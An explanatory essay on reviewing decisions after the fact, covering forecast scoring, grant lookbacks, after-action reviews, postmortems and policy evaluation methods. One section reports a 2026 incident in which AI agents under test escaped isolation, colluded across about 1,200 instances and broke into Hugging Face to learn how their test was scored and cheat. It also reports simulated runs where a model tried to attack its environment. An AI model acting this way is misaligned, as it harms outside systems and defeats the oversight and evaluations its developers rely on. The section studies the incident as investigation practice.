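Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of an event, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70 percent forecast contributes 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, only a little better. A forecaster who only ever said 68 or 32 percent, and whose predicted events happened at exactly those rates, would score about the same.

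The staff were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 60 percent chance happened roughly 60 percent of the time. The exception was predictions above 90 percent, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. They were weaker at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't, perhaps because they wrote most predictions in seconds or minutes.

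Even the modest score may overstate how accurate the predictions were. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could unintentionally interpret an ambiguous result generously. About 45 percent of the predictions that were ready to be scored had no true-or-false verdict, and these may differ from the rest. Some predictions were also about the funder's own behaviour, such as an 80 percent chance that it would want to renew a grant.

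GiveWell's forecasts for New Incentives have similar problems. GiveWell counts 8 of 21 as accurate, but that count ignores the probability it gave each one. The 21 forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.30, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time. Several concern nearly the same event, so they are not 21 separate tests, and at least six are about GiveWell's own later grants or analysis. GiveWell also admits that it made no explicit forecast of enrolment numbers. GiveWell (2024) had reviewed its forecasts more widely and found that it was often too optimistic about timelines. It planned to repeat that review every year.

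### An outsider's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

A funder can also let someone else evaluate its grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed two rounds of the fund's grants at least two years after the money was paid out. The Long-Term Future Fund had explained many of its choices at the time, as in *April 2019* (2019), so Sempere could compare the results with those explanations.

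| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. He found that disappointing at first, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. But 11 of the 23 grants in the table, or 48 percent, at least met expectations, and the figure would be 74 percent if the six unknown cases did too. Sempere had relied mainly on brief internet searches. When he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so it would be a mistake to treat a lack of public information as failure.

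Sempere also had to decide for himself what level of success counted as expected. He rated a $39,000 grant for videos about AI alignment as more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, though it was still uncertain whether the videos had led anyone to do useful research. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, so even an outside reviewer may be too close to some grantees. He kept most of his individual verdicts private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks, so others can't check them.

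### Errors, shared credit and rejected applicants

Publishing the calculations costs less than hiring an outsider to check them. Twelve days after publishing its New Incentives lookback, GiveWell discovered that it had used expected costs instead of actual ones. It had credited its full $120 million of funding with averting 27,000 deaths, when its own method gave about 45,000. It had also included money that New Incentives had not yet spent. GiveWell rechecked its work because of an outside critique about a different issue. In response to one outside estimate, *Sanity check*, GiveWell traced most of the disagreement to how many children each side assumed its money had enrolled. The cost error made GiveWell look worse, not better, but outsiders couldn't have questioned the figures if GiveWell had kept them private.

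Funders also tend to start with the grants that are easiest to measure. GiveWell chose the grants for its first two lookbacks partly because enough time had passed to see meaningful outcomes. That is sensible, but the reviewed grants may not represent the rest. GiveWell has since reviewed several grants for advising governments, including the one in Tanzania. Officials there told GiveWell researcher Adam Salisbury in interviews that the advisers had improved the government's forecasts of how much amoxicillin it would need. Interviews can't establish what would have happened without the advisers, but a specific account like this is more useful than general praise.

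A funder's later estimate of a research grant's value may not use any results from the research. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant for a trial of a tuberculosis treatment. More than a year later, staff lowered its chance of success from 40 to 30 percent, but decided that their money would bring the treatment forward by three years instead of one. These changes multiply the estimated benefit by 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, before a reduction for slower adoption. The grant looked better mainly because the funder had changed its opinion about what would have happened without it.

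Dividing credit between funders is difficult even when everyone agrees on the result. Suppose two funders each give $500,000 to a project that needs $1 million and saves 100 lives. If the project would have failed had either one declined, each can truthfully claim 100 lives, and their claims add up to 200. If either would have paid the full $1 million had the other declined, neither made a difference, and the total is zero.

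The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that Sempere mentions, averages what each funder adds across every order in which the funders could have joined. In both cases it credits each funder with 50 lives. The credits add up to the correct total, but they don't show whether a particular funder was needed, which that funder has to know before giving again.

In practice funders use rougher adjustments. GiveWell reduced its estimate for New Incentives by 14 percent to account for effects on other funders. For a cheaper way to detect lead in paint, Open Philanthropy attributed 10 percent of the benefit to developing the method and claimed 80 percent of that share, or 8 percent of the total. It called the 10 percent speculative and thought anything from 5 to 20 percent was plausible. The grant would have passed its funding bar even at 5 percent, so the exact share did not affect the decision,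 but it would affect an estimate of the funder's total impact.

Sometimes a funder can't say with any confidence how much of a result it should take credit for. Open Philanthropy provided most of the money for campaigns that persuaded more than 200 American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. But companies had made the first pledges before the funding began, and Davis acknowledged that much or all of the campaigns' success may have been inevitable after that.

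None of these reviews follows rejected applicants, so they can't reveal the best projects the funder missed. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. This helps donors judge where the fund sets its threshold, but the details are fictionalised, so donors can't check what happened to the applicants later. The cut-off studies and the New Zealand lottery show that researchers can follow rejected applicants.

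### Reviews of AI safety grants

No funder appears to have published a review of its AI safety grants in 2025 or 2026 that is comparable to GiveWell's lookbacks. Outsiders would struggle to produce one. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, but 52 grantees asked it not to publish reports on theirs. EA Funds is now closing that fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which will have a full-time team and make early-stage grants quickly, with a tolerance for failure. Because the new fund will tolerate failure, it is more important that it write down the odds of success for each grant.

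*Regranting in 2026* argues for giving many people with specialised knowledge their own grant budgets and increasing the budgets of those who make good grants. This would give the organisers a practical reason to review old grants, but they would have to decide which ones were good. If they decided after a year, they would mostly be judging papers, hires and reputations, because it would be too early to tell whether most safety projects reduce any risk.

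## After-action reviews and postmortems when there is no clear outcome

A lookback needs at least a rough estimate of what a grant achieved. When it is too early to make that estimate, the people involved can still examine how they made the decision and carried it out. The best-known methods for this come from the US Army and from software companies, which mostly use them on events that are already over.

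### The Army's four questions

An after-action review is a structured discussion of what people intended, what happened, why, and what to change. The U.S. Army introduced it in the mid-1970s to learn from simulated battles, according to ASCD's *How a Military Feedback Model Could Foster Instructional Change*. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, calls the Army one of the few organisations to have made such reflection standard procedure.

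An after-action review brings together the soldiers who took part and a facilitator. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Leaders Guide to AAR* (2023), they first go over what was supposed to happen, based on the commander's intent. They then establish what did happen, why, and what to do next time. The facilitator asks questions and lets the soldiers find the answers. For example, if a platoon reached a bridge two hours late, the discussion might reveal that two squads had different maps. The platoon would then compare maps before the next exercise.

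The Comprehensive Center Network's *After Action Review Guide* recommends holding the review during the event or immediately afterwards. The questions are based on standards the group set when planning the event, and the group tests its conclusions on the next event. Companies often copy the procedure without the habit of honest discussion. Wharton Executive Education's *Nano Tools for Leaders* (2021) quotes the management writer Peter Senge's complaint that people reduce the review to "a sterile technique."

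### The blameless postmortem

Software engineers write a postmortem after a failure such as an outage. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide in advance what will trigger one, such as any loss of data or a fault that the monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for one. The postmortem identifies what contributed to the failure without accusing a person or team of bad behaviour, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know.

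Medrano (2022) reproduces Google's sample postmortem, in which a Shakespeare search service fails for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet. The postmortem records the date, authors, impact (an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries), causes (unusually heavy demand and a software fault that used up resources) and progress on the follow-up work.

Google says that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable, but it bases this on its own experience, without a comparison group. Funders would also benefit from agreeing in advance on what triggers a review, because a foundation that chooses afterward which decisions to review will mostly pick the ones that embarrassed it.

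### What the experiments measured

The evidence for after-action reviews, also called debriefs, is better. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples containing 2,136 people or teams. Debriefs improved performance by an average *d* of 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. Muñoz et al. (2022) cite a later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur, which covered 61 studies and found a *d* of 0.79.

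Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as a 25 percent improvement. Their percentages match a conversion of *d* into percentiles. With a *d* of 0.67, the average debriefed team would do better than about 75 percent of teams that were not debriefed, which puts it 25 percentile points above their median. It would not necessarily do 25 percent more work or make 25 percent fewer mistakes.

The average also hides some large differences:

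| Studies in the 2013 meta-analysis | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Simulated tasks (40 samples) | 0.70 |
| Real settings (6 samples) | 0.56 |
| Objective measures of performance | 0.58 |
| Subjective ratings of performance | 1.07 |
| With a facilitator (34 samples) | 0.75 |
| Without a facilitator (2 samples) | 0.25 |

In 29 of the samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the gain, but the 17 samples with a separate control group had a similar average of 0.72. According to an evidence summary from ACU, an Australian university, the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. Debriefs probably help with the kinds of task in these studies, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

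Those tasks are very different from choosing a research strategy. Most were simulations, for example of medical emergencies, with a clear goal and a result that researchers could measure soon afterwards. Studies reported an average of about three debriefs of around 18 minutes each, so people often had another chance to apply what they had learned. A foundation entering a new field has no such quick result or repeated practice, so the two meta-analyses don't show that debriefs improve strategic decisions.

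Performance seemed to improve much more in subjective ratings than in objective measurements. This is another reason for caution, because reviews of strategy usually have only ratings, often from the people who made the decision.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also excluded reviews meant mainly to evaluate people, because participants share less when they fear the consequences. These studies therefore did not test reviews that a funder uses to decide which programme officers keep their budgets. A funder that uses reviews this way may need one discussion for learning and a separate process for holding people to account.

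### Judging how people made the choice

A dated decision record lets reviewers assess a choice without knowing how it turned out. Before acting, the decision makers write down the options they considered, their reasons, the odds they assign to particular results and what would change their minds. Reviewers can then check whether the decision makers missed an obvious option or ignored evidence they had, and score any forecasts that have resolved.

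The evidence for decision records is mostly indirect. Written odds guard against hindsight bias, and Open Philanthropy's scored predictions show that a funder can record odds on a large scale, but neither shows that records lead to better choices. The meta-analysis doesn't show this either, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded private diaries and required more than one source of information. Still, a record takes perhaps an hour to write, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

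A premortem can improve the record. The team imagines that the project has failed, and each member writes down possible reasons alone, so that nobody has to be the first to criticise the plan aloud. The team then shares the reasons and changes the plan where it can. If the project later fails, a reviewer can check whether the actual cause was on the list and what the team did about it.

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it was certain than when told it was only possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but neither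 experiment showed that premortems make real projects more successful.

A team that reviews only its failures misses much of what it could learn. Ellis and Davidi (2005) studied Israeli soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. Those who discussed their successes as well as their failures improved more than those who discussed only failures. Navigation gives quick feedback, so this result too may not carry over to strategy. A funder still has good reason to review successes, since a success may have come from a careless decision that happened to work.

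Near misses are especially easy to overlook. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to rate the manager of a space mission. When luck alone had saved the mission, people rated the manager about as highly as when nothing had gone wrong, and much higher than when the mission had failed. This is outcome bias again, and an organisation may miss a warning because the event ended well.

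In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organisations with very few cases to learn from could study a rare event in more detail, from several points of view and by more than one standard of success. Organisations can also study things that almost happened, or work through imagined histories. A foundation that rejected a proposal by one vote, for example, might ask what would have changed that vote.

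March and colleagues noted that near misses are ambiguous. If two aircraft narrowly avoid a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that the precautions work. They also warned that everyone in an organisation can agree on a wrong interpretation, and that more detail may only make it more convincing. Their paper is a theoretical argument with examples, so it gives funders good questions to ask but doesn't show that asking them leads to better decisions.

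### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Two events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that reviewers can learn a lot about an incident but little about a strategic choice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour.

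METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and could follow events almost hour by hour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

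They also checked how complete their evidence was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board. An earlier draft relied on only about 285 transcripts, and they revised it substantially after OpenAI gave them more.

The reconstruction relied heavily on AI agents because there was far too much text for three people to read, and the agents made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where its report notes otherwise. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how training had produced the behaviour. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader criticised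 OpenAI's terms as too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

A near miss also preceded the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of the earlier signs. According to METR, agents had gained unauthorised access to an internal system in late June and were already leaving messages for one another. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability and approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack began four days later.

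The judgement that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming is unreliable because of hindsight bias. A fair reviewer would ask what staff knew on 7 July, and whether they treated the outage as a software fault or as evidence about how the agents behaved. She would also ask how many similar warnings had led to nothing, which a complete log would show. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones independently, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

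OpenAI could even test some counterfactuals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says retrospective testing suggests the company's production safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI also built a simulated version of the test in which agents could try to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried in 56 percent of runs without those safeguards, while a newer model, Astra, never did. Simulations can miss something important about the real event, but engineers can repeat them under different conditions.

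### Reviewing the training pause

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and nobody can observe how that summer would have gone without the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk.

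A one-page review of the decision, based on OpenAI's public statements up to 1 September, might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did OpenAI decide? | To pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and to hold back its largest run for longer |
| What did it know? | Its test environment had failed to contain agents, and Astra might reach the Critical level |
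| What was the aim? | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring before continuing |
| What else could it have done? | Kept training while fixing security, paused only runs with access to tools, or waited for outsiders to approve the fixes |
| What odds did it give? | None published |
| What did the pause cost? | "Great cost and delays" from the security work as a whole, with no figure for the pause |
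| What has happened since? | OpenAI introduced stronger isolation and monitoring, and restarted the large run on 28 August |
| Was the decision reasonable? | Probably, since the danger was real and the pause was short and reversible, but OpenAI published no comparison with narrower options |
| What remains unknown? | Whether continued training would have led to another incident |

The reviewer has to supply the alternatives herself, but they are plausible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival laboratory, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Anthropic was judging different models and systems, so its view doesn't show that OpenAI's pause was unnecessary.

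She also has to keep track of what OpenAI knew at each date. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said only that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did have them. That later finding doesn't make the original decision any wiser. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the pause gives its exact dates, so she can't tell how much of the evidence about Astra was available when the pause began.

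The most important omission is the odds. Suppose staff had written that another serious breach within a month had a 4 percent chance without the pause and a 1 percent chance with it. On these invented figures, the pause reduced the chance of a breach by 3 percentage points, so it was worthwhile if a breach would do more than about 33 times as much harm as the pause did (1 / 0.03 ≈ 33). Critics could then have challenged either probability or the estimate of harm.

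A quiet month would barely help to settle that argument. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks it equally likely that the pause cut the risk from 4 to 1 percent and that it made no difference. After a month without a breach, the probability that it cut the risk rises only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.96) ≈ 51 percent.

She would learn more by asking which fixes engineers could have made while training continued, and whether outside testers can still break out of the new environment. OpenAI restarted its research workloads at different times, after checking each one and resuming those it considered safe. Any difference between the records of workloads with the new controls and those without could therefore be a selection effect.

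## Evaluating public policies and regulations after adoption

OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks at one company, so a reviewer had little to compare it with. A public rule usually covers many people or companies for years, and places without it can serve as a comparison group.

### Comparing two changes

Suppose one region bans old diesel lorries and its neighbour does not. Yearly hospital admissions for asthma, per 10,000 children, change as follows:

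| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the ban | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Neighbouring region | 44 | 40 | −4 |

Admissions also fell next door, perhaps because of a mild winter, so the ban probably did not cause the whole fall of 12. Difference-in-differences, the method economists applied to HHMI's investigators, subtracts the neighbour's change:

effect = (*T*after − *T*before) − (*C*after − *C*before) = (38 − 50) − (40 − 44) = −8

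Here *T* is the region with the ban and *C* is the comparison region. Without the ban, the region would have had an estimated 46 admissions per 10,000 children rather than 38, so the ban prevented an estimated 8 per 10,000.

This estimate relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that admissions in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the ban. *How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026) gives the assumption as a formula:

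E[*Y*ᵢₜ(0)] = *α*ᵢ + *β*ₜ

*Y*ᵢₜ(0) is the number of admissions region *i* would have in year *t* without a ban, *α*ᵢ is the region's usual level, and *β*ₜ is whatever affects every region that year. Subtracting admissions before the ban from admissions after it removes *α*, and subtracting the neighbour's change removes *β*, which leaves only the effect of the ban. The regions can therefore start at different levels, as long as their admissions would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

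The method also assumes that nobody reacted before the ban began. If hauliers replaced their lorries early, admissions had already fallen to 50 partly because of the ban, and the estimate of 8 is too small.

Several years of earlier data help because an evaluator can check whether the regions used to move together, as Egami and Yamauchi explain in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (2021). Suppose the gap between them had shrunk from 8 to 6 in the year before the ban. It might have shrunk to 4 without the ban, in which case the region would have had 44 admissions and the ban prevented only 6. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops this kind of correction, which projects the earlier trend forward, but the evaluator still has to assume that the trend would have continued.

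An evaluation's conclusion can depend on how it treats differences in trends before adoption. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined how an online consultation system affected antibiotic prescribing. A standard check found no significant difference in trends before adoption. But when the researchers allowed for the slight difference they had seen to continue in a straight line, the system's estimated effect was no longer significant in any period.

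When places adopt a rule at different times, evaluators can make more comparisons, but some can mislead. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) warns that the traditional calculation may be biased if a policy's effect changes over time. For example, a ban might prevent 4 admissions in its first year and 8 in its second. If region A adopts it a year before region B, then in the year B starts, admissions fall by 4 in B and by another 4 in A, so comparing the two shows no effect. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each region only with places that have not yet adopted the ban.

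### Building a comparison from several places

Sometimes no single neighbour is similar enough. The synthetic control method combines several places into a weighted average that closely matches the place with the policy in the years before it began. The estimated effect in year *t* is

*Y*₁ₜ − Σ *w*ⱼ *Y*ⱼₜ,

where *Y*₁ₜ is the result in the place with the policy, *Y*ⱼₜ is the result in comparison place *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ are at least zero and add up to 1.

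In 2010 Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the synthetic control method to study the tobacco tax and anti-smoking programme that California voters approved in 1988. A mix of five other states closely matched California's cigarette sales before the programme. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than this mix predicted. The researchers then repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states as if that state had adopted the programme instead. California's sales diverged from its mix more than any other state's did, relative to how closely the two had matched before.

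The method assumes that the mix of comparison states would have kept tracking California without the programme. A long, close match makes this more plausible, but it can't rule out some other change that affected only California after 1988. The method also assumes that the programme didn't affect the comparison states. If Californians had bought their cigarettes in Nevada instead, sales there would have risen and the programme would have looked more successful than it was.

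### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Governments usually forecast a rule's costs before adopting it, so evaluators can check the forecast later, much as GiveWell does in its lookbacks. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) checks the forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated total costs for 14 of the rules and underestimated them for only 3.

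The two main American agencies in the study, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it, and many of their estimates were accurate. Total cost is this unit cost multiplied by the quantity removed, and the agencies often got the quantity wrong. The working-paper version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covered 25 rules and found that regulators had expected too large a reduction for nine of them and too small a reduction for four.

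The working paper also uses a hypothetical case to show how much the verdict depends on the measure. A regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each and to cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25. In fact there are 200 factories, each spends $100,000, and their emissions fall only from 50 units a day to 25.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per factory | $200,000 | $100,000 |
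| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total daily reduction | 7,500 units | 5,000 units |
| Cost per unit of daily reduction | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The regulator's forecast was twice the true cost per factory, exactly right in total and a third too low per unit.

New technology explains some of the overestimates. When the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts expected the cleaning equipment to remove 80 to 85 percent of the gas, but it typically removed about 95 percent. Regulators also sometimes estimated the highest plausible cost instead of the likely one, or weakened a rule without updating the cost estimate.

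Regulators were especially likely to overestimate the costs of market-based rules, such as tradable pollution permits, and did so for seven of the eight in the working paper. But such rules are a tiny share of all regulation, and Harrington and colleagues suspected that they appeared so often because permit prices are easy to find and economists like to study these rules. This selection effect could make regulators' forecasts look more pessimistic than they usually are.

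Benefits are harder to check than costs. A company can report what it spent on a filter, but nobody can count the people who would have fallen ill without it. Estimates of benefits and costs can also be wrong in different directions, depending on what caused the errors.

| | Total cost | Total benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Half as much pollution to remove | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |
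| Cleaning costs half as much | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |

The regulator overestimated the total cost by the same amount in both cases, but the rule did less good than expected in one and more in the other. An overestimate of costs is therefore not enough to show that a rule was better than it seemed.

The US Environmental Protection Agency faced this problem when it reassessed its 2011 rule on mercury from power stations and concluded that it had greatly overestimated the cost. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) points out that uncertainty about costs, which is especially high in the energy sector, makes benefits uncertain too, because some of them may happen without the rule. If cheap natural gas closes a coal plant, for example, its owner never has to buy a filter, but the cleaner air isn't a benefit of the rule.

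### One question and 73 teams

Even with good data, an evaluator has to choose a comparison group, a period and a way to measure the result. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tested how much such choices matter. They gave 73 teams of social scientists the same surveys from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams submitted their plans before running their analyses. Nobody needed a striking result, because every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever they found.

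The teams ran 1,253 statistical models. With each team weighted equally, about a quarter of the estimates showed a statistically significant fall in support, 17 percent showed a significant rise, and the rest showed neither. The teams reached 89 overall conclusions, because some drew separate conclusions about the number of immigrants already in a country and about recent changes in that number.

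| Conclusion about the hypothesis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 54 | 60.7% |
| Supported | 23 | 25.8% |
| Not testable with these data | 12 | 13.5% |

(The paper misprints the second share as 28.5 percent.)

Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, and measured the researchers' expertise and views on immigration. Together, these factors left 95.2 percent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Teams with more expertise did not agree more closely with each other, and a team's prior opinions did not predict its results.

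Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the study tested several hypotheses, not one. The teams could use at least two measures of immigration and six questions about policy, on subjects from jobs to housing. Immigration might well reduce support for public housing but not for pensions, so a team that found an effect on housing would not contradict a team that found none on pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than to find the best test of the hypothesis.

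Engzell's objection is a good reason not to treat the whole spread as disagreement, but it doesn't fully explain why some teams said the data supported the general hypothesis while others rejected it. Studies like this one have had similar results in other fields. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes one in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on a single set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the images the same way.

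Evaluators would probably disagree less about whether a lorry ban reduced asthma admissions than about the immigration question, because the lorry question is narrower. But if admissions had fallen by 7 in a second neighbouring region, compared with 4 in the first, choosing the second for comparison would reduce the estimated effect from 8 to 5. The usual margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from such choices. A government can reveal this uncertainty by giving the same data to several independent teams, and can limit it by agreeing on the outcome and comparison group before anyone sees the results.

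### How much evaluation governments do

Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts for the working paper. Several remembered detailed evidence about particular rules, but that evidence turned out not to exist, and the final sample included only 18 American federal rules. The agencies had no general legal duty to check their own forecasts and little incentive to do so, since a study costs money and may embarrass them. Independent researchers did most of the detailed studies.

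American presidents have repeatedly told agencies to review old rules. In 2011 Barack Obama asked them, in Executive Order 13563, to plan regular reviews and look for rules that were outdated, ineffective, insufficient or too burdensome. In 2025 Donald Trump told them, in Executive Order 14192, to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. An agency with that target has a strong reason to look for costly rules, and much less to measure what the others achieve.

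Under its "evaluate first" principle, the European Commission should evaluate an existing law before proposing to change it. World Commerce Review's *Better regulation in the EU needs a fresh start* describes how the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of these evaluations. According to Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025), the Board found that quality reached an all-time low in 2024. Many evaluations relied too heavily on opinions, often from small groups of people who had chosen to respond, and their conclusions often did not match the evidence.

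British ministers generally have to include a review clause when they regulate business through secondary legislation, with the first post-implementation review due within five years. An independent watchdog, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), checks these reviews and also checks impact assessments, which forecast a proposal's effects. At least 43 of the 77 submissions it received in 2024–25 were impact assessments (RPC, 2025). A new framework has moved the RPC's scrutiny earlier in the policy process, which may prevent bad rules but doesn't show whether the forecasts were right.

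Britain also pays for some evaluations directly. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation Accelerator Fund (Phase 5)* (2026) lists £4.7 million for 40 projects, an average of about £118,000 each. AI is one of the priority areas.

### Planning the comparison in advance

Evaluations are easier when a government plans them before a rule takes effect. The economist Michael Greenstone argued in 2009 that agencies should try out rules on a small scale, in ways that allow rigorous testing. For instance, a regulator could choose at random which factories get extra inspections. Random selection would make those factories comparable to the rest, just as it makes the winners of a funding lottery comparable to the losers.

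If every factory must eventually follow the rule, the regulator can randomise the starting dates. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that with random dates the standard difference-in-differences estimate is correct on average for a particular weighted average of the rule's effects. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that early and late adopters would have followed the same trend without the rule. But late starters know the rule is coming and may prepare for it, and once every factory has started, no comparison group remains for measuring long-run effects.

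A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, which forces legislators to decide whether to renew it. The clause doesn't create a comparison group, so legislators may reach that date knowing little more than when they adopted the law. It can also change the law's effects, because a company may not buy expensive equipment to comply with a rule that could disappear in three years. Staggering the law's start dates and setting its expiry a few years after the last of them would give legislators both a deadline and some evidence.

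### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with most duties starting later. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" AI systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit, or safety components in products such as medical devices. The duties for sensitive uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for products apply from 2 August 2028.

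The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explained that delays in technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Legislators had some experience of putting the Act into practice, but they could not have evaluated the high-risk duties because these had never applied.

The European Commission published its first yearly review of the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses in May 2026, as the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It said it could evaluate the bans more substantively only once they had applied for at least a year. The Commission searched 3,791 reported AI incidents and identified a possible gap in the law on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The July amendment banned such systems starting in December 2026.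 Incident reports can reveal gaps like this, but the database relies mostly on media coverage, so a rise in reports could mean more harm or just more reporting on AI.

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the Act's later reviews. The amendment postponed the duties but not these reviews, so evaluators will have much less experience of the duties to work with.

| Review due by | Sensitive uses: planned experience | Sensitive uses: now | Products: planned experience | Products: now |
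|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 (lists and supervision) | 24 months | 8 months | 12 months | none |
| 2 August 2029 (whole Act) | 36 months | 20 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2 August 2031 (enforcement) | 60 months | 44 months | 48 months | 36 months |

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to pay particular attention in its 2028 review to authorities' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. These are worth knowing, but only the last is an outcome, and it concerns business rather than safety or rights. The 2029 review is broader, but the article does not require the Commission to estimate what would have happened without the Act.

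An evaluator would have several imperfect comparisons. The duties apply in all member states on the same date, so she can't compare early and late adopters within the EU. Some countries may enforce the duties sooner than others, but they may also differ in how much their companies use AI. Hiring systems come under the duties eight months before medical devices, but the two have little in common, so it would be hard to defend the assumption of parallel trends.

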